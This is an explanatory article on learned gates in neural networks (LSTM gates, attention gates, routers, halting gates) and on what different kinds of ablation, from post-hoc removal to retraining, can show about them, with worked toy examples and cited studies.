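# What Ablation Can Show About Learned Gates in Neural Networks

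## What is a learned gate, and how is one ablated?

A learned gate is a part of a neural network that controls how much of another signal gets through. It produces a number, usually between 0 and 1, and the network multiplies the signal by that number, so 0 blocks the signal and 1 lets it all through. The number comes from weights that are trained along with the rest of the network, so the gate may end up doing something quite different from what its designers intended. Researchers usually find out what it does by ablating it, which means removing or neutralising the gate and looking at what changes.

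### Training, seeds and perplexity

A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or an image, into an output through a long series of simple calculations, mostly multiplications and additions. The adjustable numbers in those calculations are its weights. Training usually starts from random weights and runs the network on many examples. A loss function measures the distance between each prediction and the true answer (Conan, 2025, *On the Mechanistic Interpretability of Neural Networks for Causality in Bio-statistics*). The training procedure then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. The gradient gives that direction for each weight. If a weight's gradient is always zero, training to lower the loss doesn't change that weight.

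Inference means running the trained network without changing its weights. Researchers can also freeze some weights during training, which keeps them fixed while the others change.

A random number generator sets a network's starting weights and usually the order of its training examples, and the seed is the number that starts the generator. The same recipe with a different seed produces a different network, sometimes a very different one. *Generic Triple-Latent Compression with Gated Associative Retrieval* (2026) reports that a small model with an added gate averaged 41.9% accuracy on a recall task over three seeds, against 25.0% for a transformer (the architecture behind current language models). It also reports that the network from one seed learned exact retrieval while the other two stayed near the old failure level, so the average does not describe any of the three networks.

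Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts text. Take the probability that the model gave to each word (strictly, each token, a word or piece of a word) that actually came next, average the negative logarithms, and undo the logarithm:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(\text{token}_i)\Big)$$

A model that gave probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8 to two successive tokens has a perplexity of 4, the same as if it had guessed evenly among four candidates each time. Lower perplexity is better. In *Routing Absorption in Sparse Attention*, Aquino-Michaels (2026) trained a transformer with 31 million weights to a perplexity of 37.32, a figure that is useful only in comparison with other perplexities on the same text.

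### The gate as a product

In its simplest form a gate is one factor in a product:

$$\text{output} = g(x)\, v(x)$$

Here $v(x)$ is the gated signal and $g(x)$ is the gate. The network computes both from its input $x$ with trained weights. Most gates pass a weighted sum through the sigmoid function, $\sigma(a) = 1/(1+e^{-a})$, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

Suppose the input has two entries, the signal is $v(x) = 3x_1 + x_2$, and the gate is $g(x) = \sigma(2x_1 - x_2)$. For the input (1, 2), the signal is 5 and the gate is σ(0) = 0.5, so the output is 2.5. For (2, 1), the signal is 7 and the gate is σ(3) ≈ 0.95, so nearly all of the signal passes and the output is 6.67. For (0, 3), the signal is 3 but the gate is σ(−3) ≈ 0.05, so the output is only 0.14.

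Multiplying by $g$ also affects training. A small change in $v$ changes the output by $g$ times as much, so on the input (0, 3) the weights used to compute $v$ get about a twentieth of the training signal they would get if the gate were fully open.

### The kinds of gate

The oldest gates in common use belong to recurrent networks, which read a sequence one element at a time and carry a summary of it, the state, from step to step. Fan (2026), in *The Homunculus in Deep Learning*, sets out the two standard designs. The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, updates its memory $c$ by

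$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot \tilde{c}_t$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry and $\tilde{c}_t$ is the new content on offer. The forget gate $f_t$ controls how much of the old memory survives, and the input gate $i_t$ how much new content enters. The gated recurrent unit, or GRU, makes one update gate do both jobs:

$$h_t = z_t \odot h_{t-1} + (1 - z_t) \odot \tilde{h}_t$$

When $z_t$ is near 1, the network copies its old state forward, and when it is near 0, the network overwrites that state. *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) uses the opposite convention, in which $z$ multiplies the new content. Its starting bias of −2 puts the gate at about 0.12, so the model keeps 88% of its previous state by default. Under Fan's convention, the same 0.12 would keep 12%. Anyone who "closes" an update gate therefore has to check which formula the network uses.

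Transformers have no such state to carry. They use attention, in which each position in a text draws information from other positions: the network scores every pair of positions, turns the scores into shares that add up to one (the softmax function does this), and takes the weighted sum. Several attention heads do this in parallel. A gate can act on the scores. Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Training Trajectories Determine Circuit Removability in Annealable Soft-Prior Transformers*, add a gated term to the usual score:

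$$S_{ij} = \frac{Q_i K_j^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}} + g\,B_{ij}$$

The first part is the ordinary match between positions $i$ and $j$. $B_{ij}$ is a learned preference for certain distances between them, and $g$, one number per head, controls how strongly distance counts. (A second gated term, for similarity of content, works the same way.) Aquino-Michaels gates every pair of positions separately. Two small weight matrices compute a gate score $G_{ij}$ for each pair, and the network multiplies that pair's attention entry by $\sigma(G_{ij})$, so the gate controls which positions each position reads from.

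Other gates act on what comes out of attention. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, write theirs as

$$Y' = Y \odot \sigma(XW)$$

where $Y$ is what a head has gathered and $X$ is the layer's input. It controls how much of the gathered material goes on to the next step. It can hold one value per head or one per element, and the first option is cheap: 1.6 million extra weights in a model of 15 billion.

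A mixture-of-experts layer holds many subnetworks, the experts, and a gate called the router, which sends each token to a few of them:

$$y = \sum_{i \in \text{top-}k} p_i(x)\,E_i(x), \qquad p(x) = \text{softmax}(W_r x)$$

The router controls which experts $E_i$ process the token and how much each contributes. Qiu and colleagues' largest models have 128 experts per layer and use eight per token.

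Halting gates control how long a network computes. Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò (2026), in *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers*, study transformers that apply the same block of layers again and again. After loop $t$ the gate gives a probability $e_t = \sigma(g_\phi(h_t))$ of stopping there, provided the network has not stopped already, which makes the overall probability of stopping at loop $t$

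$$q_t = e_t \prod_{j<t} (1 - e_j)$$

with whatever remains going to the last loop. If the gate gives 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 on the first three of four loops, the stopping probabilities are 0.2, 0.4, 0.36 and 0.04. At inference the network stops once the running total passes a threshold. With a threshold of 0.5 that happens after the second loop, where the total is 0.6. In training the same $q_t$ sets how much the prediction at each loop counts towards the loss, so this gate has two jobs from the start.

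Finally, a gate can act on the input features and control how much of each one enters the network. In *Gate-Based Feature Importance in Simulation-Based Inference for EEG*, Deshmukh, Brenner and colleagues (2026) feed a network seven summary statistics of simulated EEG, the brain's electrical activity recorded by electrodes on the scalp. A small subnetwork gives each statistic $z_i$ a weight $\alpha_i$, which varies from sample to sample, and the main network receives $z_i \alpha_i$. *EEGHyena2* (2026), a model that decodes text from EEG, instead learns one gate value for each of 840 combinations of frequency band and electrode. Each value starts at σ(4) ≈ 0.982 and is adjusted during training. The gate is still learned, but its trained values are the same for every input, so $g(x)$ in the general formula becomes a constant $g$.

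### Soft gates and hard gates

A soft gate can take any value from 0 to 1, while a hard gate is either on or off. Many real gates mix the two. A router, for example, makes a hard choice of experts and then weights them softly. The halting gate of Popescu and colleagues is soft in training and becomes a hard stop at inference.

Hard gates are difficult to train because their gradient is zero almost everywhere. If a gate opens whenever its score is above zero, raising the score from 1.3 to 1.31 leaves the gate open and changes neither the output nor the loss. The gradient is therefore zero and gives no indication of which way to move the score. The output changes only at a score of zero, where it jumps and so has no slope.

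Aquino-Michaels tested a hard gate that kept the 64 top-scoring positions out of 512 for each query. Perplexity was 71.22 when the gate was nominally learning and 71.24 when it stayed frozen at random weights. No gradient from the task ever reached the "learned" gate, so the similar results don't show that learning where to attend is useless.

One workaround is to train with a soft gate and harden it afterwards. Another, the straight-through estimator, uses a hard gate to compute the output but the slope of a soft gate to compute the gradient. Mixture-of-experts routers mostly rely on the factor $p_i(x)$ in their formula, which varies smoothly and so carries a gradient back to the router even though the choice of experts provides no gradient.

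Flat stretches in a gate's function, where the slope is zero, can also disable a gate that is not strictly on or off. *Complex-valued Phase-Coherent Transformers* (2026) describes gates built from the ReLU function, which is zero for every negative input. On a copying task, the standard bias made all the gate's inputs negative, and accuracy stayed at chance (0.102). Changing only the bias, to 0, raised accuracy to 1.000. The sigmoid avoids this problem because its slope is never exactly zero.

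A sigmoid gate never outputs exactly zero, so it never fully closes, and the small amounts it lets through can add up. In *Latest Exact Match Attention* (2026), ablating the small gate values by setting them to zero at evaluation largely restored a model's recall on inputs longer than those it had trained on.

### Where ablation comes from

The French physiologist Pierre Flourens used ablation in the nineteenth century, removing parts of animals' nervous systems and observing what the animals could no longer do. In such lesion studies, according to *Causal Abstraction* (2023), researchers assume that a region is involved in producing a behaviour if damage to the region impairs that behaviour.

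*Detection Transformers Under the Knife* (Hütten, Hölken and colleagues, 2025) credits Allen Newell, a founder of artificial intelligence, with bringing the word "ablation" into engineering. Newell was writing in the 1970s about speech-understanding systems. People had deliberately built these systems part by part, but he argued that even then a single part's contribution is often unclear until somebody removes it. Ablation requires a system that still works, if less well, with a part missing.

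In machine learning, "ablation" now refers to two practices. In the more common one, researchers train a system once with a new module and once without it, then report the difference, usually to justify the module. In the other, which stays closer to neuroscience, they damage a trained network. *Ablation of a Robot's Brain* (2018) drew this contrast and used the second approach. Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019) also used it in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*. They trained a small network to read handwritten digits with 94.6% accuracy, then cut off its hidden units one at a time by setting their incoming weights to zero. Removing one unit lowered accuracy by 44.5 percentage points, while removing another lowered it by 1.4.

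The two practices can give conflicting results for the same part. Hütten and colleagues studied an object detector called DETR. Based on design comparisons its creators had published, they expected the self-attention in the encoder (the half of the network that processes the image) to be the least sensitive of the parts they compared. But zeroing half of its weights after training did more damage than ablating any of the others.

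### What a researcher can do to a gate

Applied to a gate, ablation comes down to a handful of operations.

- Close it: fix $g$ at 0.
- Open it: fix $g$ at 1.
- Hold it at its average over many inputs.
- Randomise it, by replacing its values with random ones or by leaving it at its random initial weights while the rest of the network trains. The second version is a frozen random gate.
- Train a new network from scratch without it, which is retrained ablation.
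- Freeze it after training and train other weights around it. Gate refitting is the reverse: freeze everything else and train a new gate.
- Move it, trained, into another network.

Closing, opening and averaging are post-hoc removal, since they fix the gate's value after training and leave every other weight unchanged. Freezing or moving a trained gate is gate reuse. Post-hoc removal gives the following outputs on the earlier small example.

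| Input | Gate as trained | Output as trained | Closed | Open | Held at average (0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 0.50 | 2.50 | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |
| (2, 1) | 0.95 | 6.67 | 0 | 7 | 3.5 |
| (0, 3) | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0 | 3 | 1.5 |

Closing a gate removes both the gating and the gated signal, while opening it removes only the gating, so the two ablations measure different things even for a single multiplication. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) lists zero and the mean as the usual replacement values for any ablated component, and the choice between them can change the result.

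Ablation has to be adapted for gates that cannot simply be fixed open or closed. If every expert in a router is closed, the layer has nothing to compute. The closest equivalent to removing a halting gate is a forced exit, in which Popescu and colleagues ignore the gate and take the prediction at the same loop for every input. In the softmax version of Deshmukh and colleagues' gate, the seven feature weights must add up to one, so they cannot all be fully open at once.

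### Switches that are not gates

Researchers also add their own on/off switches to take measurements. To ablate a component $c(x)$, they can write it as $m\,c(x)$, with $m = 1$ for the intact network and $m = 0$ for the ablated one. *Causal Abstraction* models ablation in general with a two-valued variable of this kind. The formula is the same as a hard gate's, but the network was trained without $m$, so its weights never adjusted to it, and setting $m$ to 1 gives back the original network exactly.

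Switches are easier to confuse with learned gates when they are themselves trained. Hütten and colleagues point out that most methods for pruning, which shrinks a network by deleting parts it can spare, add learnable components to determine what to delete. These components are trained and block signals, but they are used to find a smaller network and played no part in how the original one came to work.

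The gates of Yang and colleagues are a borderline case. In some runs training sets them freely, and in others the experimenters set them by hand, for instance holding them at 0.5 for 600 steps and then fading them to zero over the next 450. They still count as part of the network, because its other weights were trained while the gates were acting on the signal.

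## What does each kind of ablation measure?

An ablation is a small causal experiment in which researchers change one thing, keep the rest the same, and compare the losses. Ablations of gates differ mainly in what they keep the same. Post-hoc removal keeps every trained weight outside the gate, so it measures how this particular network would perform if its gate stopped working now. Retrained ablation keeps only the training setup (the data, the architecture apart from the gate, and the length of training) and lets training produce new weights. It measures how a network trained with the same setup would have performed without a gate.

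### Three losses

Three losses are enough to relate the two tests. Each gets two subscripts, one for training and then one for running, with 1 for "with the gate" and 0 for "without it":

- $L_{11}$ is the loss of a network trained and run with the gate.
- $L_{10}$ is the loss of that same network run without the gate.
- $L_{00}$ is the loss of a network trained and run without the gate.

Post-hoc removal measures $L_{10} - L_{11}$, and retrained ablation measures $L_{00} - L_{11}$. Adding and subtracting $L_{10}$ connects them:

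$$L_{00} - L_{11} = (L_{10} - L_{11}) - (L_{10} - L_{00})$$

The term $L_{10} - L_{00}$ compares a network trained with a gate but run without it to a network that never had one. It is the part of the post-hoc damage that training without the gate would have avoided. When it is large, the other weights had co-adapted with the gate, meaning they had settled at values that work only alongside it. In the linear-regression task of Yang and colleagues, for example, $L_{11}$, $L_{10}$ and $L_{00}$ were 0.0656, 0.1296 and 0.0722, so training without the gate would have avoided about nine-tenths of the damage.

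The two tests give the same number when the term is zero. The term can also be negative. If a gate helps a network learn something that remains after the gate is removed, that network does better without the gate than one trained without it, and retrained ablation gives the larger figure.

The two differences are also not equally noisy. $L_{10}$ and $L_{11}$ come from the same trained network, so a lucky seed affects both. $L_{00}$ comes from a separate training run, so $L_{00} - L_{11}$ also includes random variation between the runs. If $L_{00} - L_{11}$ is small, training each network with only one seed isn't enough to distinguish it from chance.

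### A constant gate

Suppose the target is $2x$ and the network computes $g \times w \times x$, where $g$ is a learned gate with the same value for every input and $w$ is an ordinary weight. Let the mean of $x^2$ be 1. The mean squared error is then

$$\text{loss} = \text{mean of } (gwx - 2x)^2 = (gw - 2)^2$$

Training ends at $g = 0.5$ and $w = 4$, where the loss is zero.

Closing the gate makes the output 0 and the loss $(0-2)^2 = 4$. This shows that the network's entire output passes through this product. Setting $w$ to 0 would have the same effect, so the result doesn't distinguish the gate's role from that of $w$.

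Setting the gate to 1 makes the output $4x$ and the loss again 4, this time because the output is too large. This shows that $w$ settled at a value that suits a gate of 0.5, but not that the gate helped fit the target.

Holding the gate at its mean leaves the loss at 0 because the gate is always 0.5, so there is no variation for the network to use. The network still needs the factor of 0.5 while $w$ is 4, as the result of opening the gate shows.

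Retraining without the gate gives $w = 2$ and a loss of 0, so the design doesn't need a gate for this target. But this result doesn't measure the effect of removing the gate from the already trained network, which raises its loss by 4.

If "without the gate" means "with the gate open", the identity becomes $0 = 4 - 4$, so all of the damage was avoidable. Using one meaning of "without" throughout matters. If it meant "closed", the retrained network would also output 0 whatever its $w$, $L_{00}$ would be 4, and the identity would become $4 = 4 - 0$, making the same useless gate look indispensable. When a gate multiplies the only route through a network, the sensible ungated design leaves the gate open. Yang and colleagues' gates multiply a term that the network adds to something else, so setting them to zero is a fair version of "without".

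Li and Janson, in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, offer a principled way to choose the replacement value. They take the purpose of ablating a component to be finding the best performance the model could have achieved without it, with everything else fixed. A replacement can do harm by deletion, which removes information about the input that later steps needed. It can also do harm by what they call spoofing, which feeds later steps something misleading or something they never met in training. To keep spoofing low, they set the component to the constant that gives the lowest average loss:

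$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}\big[L(M_A(X, a),\, M(X))\big]$$

Here $M(X)$ is the intact model's output and $M_A(X, a)$ is its output with component $A$ fixed at $a$. For the constant gate, $a^*$ is 0.5 and the loss is 0. A gate that never varies carries no information about $x$, so ablation had no information to delete, and the loss of 4 from opening or closing the gate came entirely from spoofing.

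The same problem occurs in real networks. Li and Janson ablated attention heads and other blocks in GPT-2 small, an early language model, on a task where it completes a sentence with the right person's name. For the median component, replacing its output with the best constant did 11.1% as much damage as replacing it with zero, and 33.0% as much as replacing it with the mean. Most of the damage from zero ablation therefore came from the choice of zero as the replacement value. These components weren't gates, but ablating a gate is open to the same error.

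### A gate that depends on the input

A constant gate is a rather extreme case, so suppose instead that the gate depends on the input. Let $x$ be +1 or −1 equally often. The target is $2x$ when $x$ is positive and 0 when it is negative. The trained network has zero loss, with $w = 2$ and a gate that is 1 for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones. A sigmoid gate can get arbitrarily close to these values.

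Opening this gate leaves the output correct on positive inputs but makes it −2 on negative ones, for an average loss of 2. Closing the gate makes the output wrong on positive inputs instead, and the loss is also 2. Holding the gate at its mean of 0.5 makes the output $x$, which is off by 1 on every input, so the loss is 1. Unlike the constant gate, this one fails the mean test, so the network does use the gate's variation. The best ungated network $wx$ has $w = 1$ and a loss of 1. If "without" means "open", the identity becomes $1 = 2 - 1$, so half of the damage was avoidable.

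If both designs also add a learned constant $b$ to the output, the gated network can still end up at $w = 2$ and $b = 0$, with the same post-hoc results as before. But the ungated network can now reach a loss of 0 with $w = 1$ and $b = 1$, since it outputs 2 for +1 and 0 for −1. The retrained result falls from 1 to 0, even though the gated network and what the gate does inside it are unchanged, because retrained ablation depends on what the rest of the design can do in place of the gate.

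### Training some parts and freezing others

The remaining tests retrain only part of the network, or start from weights that have already adjusted to the gate.

In gate reuse, the constant gate is frozen at 0.5 and a new $w$ is trained, which reaches 4 and brings the loss to 0. This shows that the other weights can work with this gate, but they could have worked with any constant except 0, so success alone is weak evidence that the gate learned anything. Showing that it did requires comparing it with another gate, such as a random one.

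In gate refitting, if $w$ is frozen at 4, the new gate goes to 0.5. If $w$ is instead frozen at 2, its value in the ungated network, the new gate goes to 1. A good refit shows that the frozen weights can support a gate that performs this well, but a poor refit may only mean that the training procedure failed to find such a gate.

In further training after removal, the gate stays fixed at its replacement value while the other weights continue training from where they were. With the gate fixed open, $w$ falls from 4 to 2 and the loss returns to 0, but with the gate fixed closed, $w$ gets no gradient, so further training cannot help. Failure to recover is hard to interpret in larger networks for much the same reason. Yang and colleagues zeroed the gates of a model on a recall task and trained it for another 2,550 steps. Accuracy rose only from 0.095 to 0.178, but a longer run or a gentler removal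 might have raised it further.

| Test | Held fixed | Varied | Claim the result licenses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-hoc removal | All weights outside the gate | The gate's value | This trained network does or doesn't depend on the gate, for this replacement value |
| Retrained ablation | Data, rest of the architecture, length of training | Presence of the gate from the start, and so every weight | Including the gate does or doesn't change the loss this recipe reaches |
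| Gate reuse | The trained gate | The weights around it | Other weights can or, with this training, did not learn to work with this gate |
| Gate refitting | All weights outside the gate | The gate's weights | The frozen weights can or, with this training, did not support a gate that performs this well |
| Further training after removal | The replacement value and the starting weights | The other weights, from their trained values | The network can or, with this much training, did not recover from losing the gate |

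### Necessary for what, sufficient for what?

People often summarise an ablation by calling a component necessary or sufficient, but both words need precise definitions. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, define both for a trained network. Activation patching means running the network on one input while overwriting some internal value with the value it had on another. If a value from a corrupted input breaks the right answer on a clean one, the original value was necessary to maintain the behaviour. If a value from the clean input restores the right answer on the corrupted one, that value was sufficient to restore the behaviour. They stress that neither implies the other.

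A gate that multiplies a signal, for example, works like a logical AND, because the output is correct only if the gate is open and the signal is correct. When both are wrong on a corrupted input, restoring only the gate lets the wrong signal through. Breaking only the gate on a clean input blocks the correct signal. Patching therefore shows that the gate is necessary but not sufficient, and a researcher who looked only for sufficient components would miss it.

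When two gated routes carry the same information, they act as a logical OR. Closing either gate alone leaves the answer intact, so neither is necessary, but restoring either one is sufficient to recover the answer. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest thinking of backup attention heads in the same way, because they take over when the usual head is disabled.

For the five tests, the words come out as follows.

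- **Post-hoc removal** shows whether the gate is necessary in this network with its present weights. Showing sufficiency takes a restoring experiment, in which the gate's clean value goes back into a corrupted run.
- **Retrained ablation** concerns the recipe. The gate is necessary if the recipe fails without it, and adding it is sufficient if the recipe then works reliably. The recall model described earlier, which learned exact retrieval on only one seed of three, falls short of that.
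- **Gate reuse** tests whether the trained gate is sufficient, given freshly trained weights around it. It doesn't test whether this gate was necessary.
- **Gate refitting** tests whether the original gate's particular weights were necessary. If a new gate does as well, they weren't.
- **Further training after removal** tests whether the gate is still necessary once the other weights may adapt. Recovery shows that it isn't, while failure shows only that it was necessary within that amount of training.

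### The dispute over retraining

The argument over whether a retrained network is a fair comparison is older, and most of it concerns input features rather than gates. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, tested methods that rank pixels by their importance to an image classifier. The usual check was to blank out the top-ranked pixels and measure how far accuracy fell. They objected that the classifier had never seen images with blanked-out pixels, so accuracy might fall because the images were unfamiliar rather than because information was missing. Their alternative, remove and retrain, blanks the pixels in both the training and test images and trains five new classifiers from random weights for each condition.

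A standard classifier scored 76.68% on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. With a random 90% of pixels blanked, it scored 0.5% without retraining and 63.53% after retraining on the blanked images. Measured by accuracy instead of loss, post-hoc removal lowered performance by about 76 points and retrained removal by about 13, so training without the pixels would have avoided about 63 points of the post-hoc drop.

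One objection to retraining is that it produces a different network. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that if accuracy falls even after retraining, the missing pixels were very likely informative to the original model too. *GANMEX* (2020) notes that removal without retraining measures "the particular model instance", while remove and retrain is more of an indicator of which features matter in the dataset. According to *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023), the accuracy that retraining can reach depends on how much information about the class is left in the altered images. It doesn't depend on whether the original network ever used that information.

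Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025) make this their main criticism in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*. Training doesn't guarantee that a model uses every relevant feature. An explanation method may correctly find the pixels a model relied on, but once those pixels are removed, the retrained model may do well using others that the original ignored, which makes the method look bad. They think this helps explain why remove and retrain rated many popular methods no better than chance. One of their remedies keeps the top-ranked pixels and retrains only the classifier's final layer, with the earlier layers frozen. The network can then adapt a little to the altered images without becoming a new one. A similar approach would make sense for a gate.

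Retraining can also change more than the removed part, so a retrained network can't be assumed to be the original minus that part. *Do unlearning algorithms learn the right features?* (2026) analyses a minimal model whose data contain an easy linear shortcut and a harder feature based on XOR (whether two inputs differ). Deleting even an arbitrarily small part of the training data can make the retrained model almost entirely drop the shortcut and learn a feature that the original lacked entirely. The paper shows this for deleting data, not for removing a gate.

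One objection to blanking pixels and retraining doesn't apply to training a network without a gate. When the blanked pixels differ from image to image, a retrained classifier can learn to predict the class from the shape of the holes, a problem that *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) traces to several earlier studies. Researchers who leave a gate out of a design leave it out for every input, so there is no such pattern to learn.

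One reason to retrain is that fixed models can behave badly on unusual inputs. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features: An Explanation and Alternatives*, examined the common practice of shuffling one feature's values among the examples and measuring the rise in loss (this is Giles Hooker, not the Sara Hooker of remove and retrain). If a model's inputs include sex and pregnancy, shuffling the pregnancy values means testing the model on pregnant men as often as on pregnant women. In their simulations with random forests and neural networks, shuffling made two strongly correlated features appear more important than other features with the same true effect. They recommend, among other things, training a new model without the feature.

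Their results for linear models show exactly what retraining changes. Take a least-squares fit in which feature $j$ has coefficient $\beta_j$ and mean $\bar{x}_j$, and let $\delta_{ij}$ be the part of its value on example $i$ that the other features can't predict. Then

$$\text{shuffling: } 2\beta_j^2 \sum_i (x_{ij} - \bar{x}_j)^2 \qquad\qquad \text{dropping and refitting: } \beta_j^2 \sum_i \delta_{ij}^2$$

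where the shuffling figure is an average over shuffles. Replacing the feature with its mean instead of shuffling it removes the factor of 2. So the fixed model loses everything the feature contributed, and the refitted model loses only what no other feature could supply. If two features have variance 1, a correlation of 0.9 and no useful relation to the rest, then $\delta$ has a variance of $1 - 0.9^2 = 0.19$. With a coefficient of 1, mean replacement costs 1 per example and refitting costs 0.19, and the other 0.81 is the avoidable part. A gate multiplies instead of adding, so the formula doesn't transfer exactly, but the reason for the gap does.

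In a toy experiment by Hooker and colleagues, ablation with and without retraining gave different results because the two tests measured different things. They generated data with 16 features, only four of which carried information about the label, and removed the 12 uninformative ones first. The retrained linear model lost nothing until those 12 were gone, while the fixed model deteriorated quickly. They took this as evidence that testing without retraining is misleading, but the test correctly showed that the fixed model relied on the uninformative features. All 16 features share a common noise term, and a least-squares model can use the uninformative features to subtract that noise from the informative ones. The retraining result was also correct, because another model could do without the uninformative features by cancelling the noise among the four informative ones.

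That also seems the best way to settle the dispute for gates. The retrained network is the right comparison for somebody deciding whether to put a gate in their next network, precisely because it is a different network, trained without the gate. It can at most suggest what a gate does in a network they already have.

Even $L_{10} - L_{11}$ describes one trained network, not its design. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, define a fixed model's reliance on a variable as the ratio of its loss with that variable scrambled to its ordinary loss. They compute the range of this ratio over all models in a class that predict nearly as well as a reference model, because equally good models can rely on a variable to very different degrees. For example, training the constant gate could have ended at $g = 0.1$ and $w = 20$, where opening the gate would raise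 the loss by 324 instead of 4.

There are also ways to avoid strange inputs without retraining. In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) propose alternatives to free shuffling that reduce or remove extrapolation, including a conditional version of model reliance. The counterpart for a gate would be to swap its value only with values it takes on similar inputs, which keeps the original network and disrupts its internal activations less.

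### Whether a gate is used, and how

Every measurement so far is a difference in loss, which reveals little about what a gate is doing. *Causal Abstraction* makes this limit precise with a simplified model of an ablated network that contains only the input, the output, and the on/off variable mentioned earlier. The model doesn't represent the values that the ablated part can take or the effect of each value, so an ablation can show that the network uses the part but not how.

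The network with the input-dependent gate has a mirror image, whose target is $2x$ for negative inputs and 0 for positive ones, and whose gate opens only for negative inputs. The loss is 2 with this gate held open, 2 with it held closed, 1 with it held at its mean, and 1 after retraining without the gate and the added constant. The original network has the same four losses, although its gate opens for the opposite inputs.

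Telling the two networks apart requires setting the gate to a meaningful value, not just a neutral one. In what *Causal Abstraction* calls an interchange intervention, the researcher fixes an internal variable at the value it has on another input and checks the output against what a proposed algorithm predicts. Suppose both networks run on −1 with the gate value copied from a run on +1. The network whose gate opens for positive inputs gets a gate value of 1 and outputs −2, while the network whose gate opens for negative inputs gets a gate value of 0 and outputs 0.

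## What do networks trained without the gate show?

By 2015 the LSTM had become a leading network for speech and handwriting, but nobody had checked systematically which of its parts it needed. The obvious way to find out was to remove a part and train the network without it.

### LSTMs with one gate missing

Greff, Srivastava and colleagues (2015), in *LSTM*, compared the standard design with eight variants, each of which changed one thing. Three of the variants lacked a gate. Besides the input and forget gates described earlier, the standard LSTM has an output gate, which controls how much of the memory the rest of the network receives at each step. They removed a gate by fixing it at 1, which held it open throughout training.

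They used three tasks: classifying each short slice of recorded speech as one of 61 sounds, transcribing handwriting from pen movements, and predicting the next notes in Bach chorales. For each design and task they trained 200 networks with randomly chosen settings, 5,400 in all, and compared the best tenth of each group.

Removing the forget gate made results significantly worse on all three tasks. Removing the input gate or the output gate made results significantly worse on speech and handwriting, but had no significant effect on music. None of the eight variants significantly beat the standard design.

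One variant drops the forget gate's own weights and sets $f_t = 1 - i_t$, so the memory fades exactly as much as new content enters. This network did about as well as the standard one on every task. So an LSTM needs some way to clear its memory, but it can manage without a separately trained gate. When $f_t$ is fixed at 1, as it is when the forget gate is removed, the network can only add to its memory, which may grow without limit. Greff and colleagues suspect that this destabilises learning.

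These experiments removed one gate at a time and left the other two in place. *The unreasonable effectiveness of the forget gate* (2018) points out that the experiments therefore never tested an LSTM with only a forget gate. When removing a gate did no harm on music, the two remaining gates may have compensated for its absence.

How much a forget gate appears to help can also depend on its value at the start of training. Fan cites a 2015 study of recurrent architectures by Jozefowicz, Zaremba and Sutskever for the common practice of giving this gate a positive starting bias. If the bias is 0 and the other inputs to the gate cancel out, the gate starts at 0.5, and about 0.1% of the memory is left after ten steps. With a bias of 2, the gate starts at 0.88, and 28% is left. A comparison in which the gate starts at 0.5 could easily underestimate its benefit.

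### Gates in the attention layers of language models

Gates are part of the LSTM's design but are optional in a transformer's attention layers. Qiu and colleagues trained more than 30 variants to find out where a gate helps. An attention head computes its attention shares by matching a query from one position against keys from the others, then uses those shares to average the positions' values. A final set of weights, the output projection, combines the heads' outputs. A gate can act on any of these quantities.

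The main comparison used mixture-of-experts models with 15 billion weights, each trained on 400 billion tokens. The ungated model has 32 query heads.

| Design | Added weights (millions) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| No gate | 0 | 6.026 |
| No gate, 48 query heads | 201 | 5.953 |
| No gate, four more experts | 400 | 5.964 |
| Gate on each head's output, one value per element | 201 | 5.761 |
| Gate on each head's output, one value per head | 1.6 | 5.792 |
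| Gate on the values | 25 | 5.820 |
| Gate on the keys | 25 | 6.016 |
| Gate on the queries | 201 | 5.981 |
| Gate after the output projection | 100 | 6.017 |

The best gate lowered perplexity by 4.4% and raised the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 58.79 to 60.82. A gate with 1.6 million weights lowered perplexity more than four extra experts with 400 million. Gates on the keys, on the queries or after the output projection made little difference.

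The comparison gives one figure per design and doesn't show how results vary across seeds, so the query gate's small gap could be chance. The gain from gating the values or the heads' outputs is much less likely to be chance. The table leaves out several other versions of these two gates, such as ones that add instead of multiplying or share one gate among all heads. All eight versions reached a perplexity between 5.761 and 5.867, lower than the best ungated model's 5.953.

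The gate also changed how the heads distribute attention. Attention shares must add up to one, so a head with nothing useful to gather must still put its attention somewhere. In many transformers it goes to the first token, which is called an attention sink. The ungated model gave the first token 46.7% of its attention on average, and the model with the best gate gave it 4.8%. A gated head can contribute nothing by closing its gate instead, and the gates in this model averaged only 0.116. Qiu and colleagues report that *Quantizable Transformers*, a 2023 study by a different group, had already found that gating attention reduces this kind of concentration in BERT, a text encoder, and in image transformers.

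One of their controls suggests that the gate helps at least partly for reasons other than removing the sink. They trained a gate that could only take values between 0.5 and 1, so it could never close. The first token kept 45.1% of the attention, but perplexity fell to 5.900, nearly half of the full gain.

How much the gate helps also depends on the test. Qiu and colleagues trained gated and ungated models on texts of up to 32,000 tokens and tested them on RULER, a benchmark for long inputs. At 32,000 tokens the gate made almost no difference, with the gated model scoring 79.77 and the ungated one 79.50. They then extended both models to 128,000 tokens with a method that adjusts how a model represents position. At that length the gated model scored 58.82 and the ungated one 31.65.

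### A gate that never learns its job

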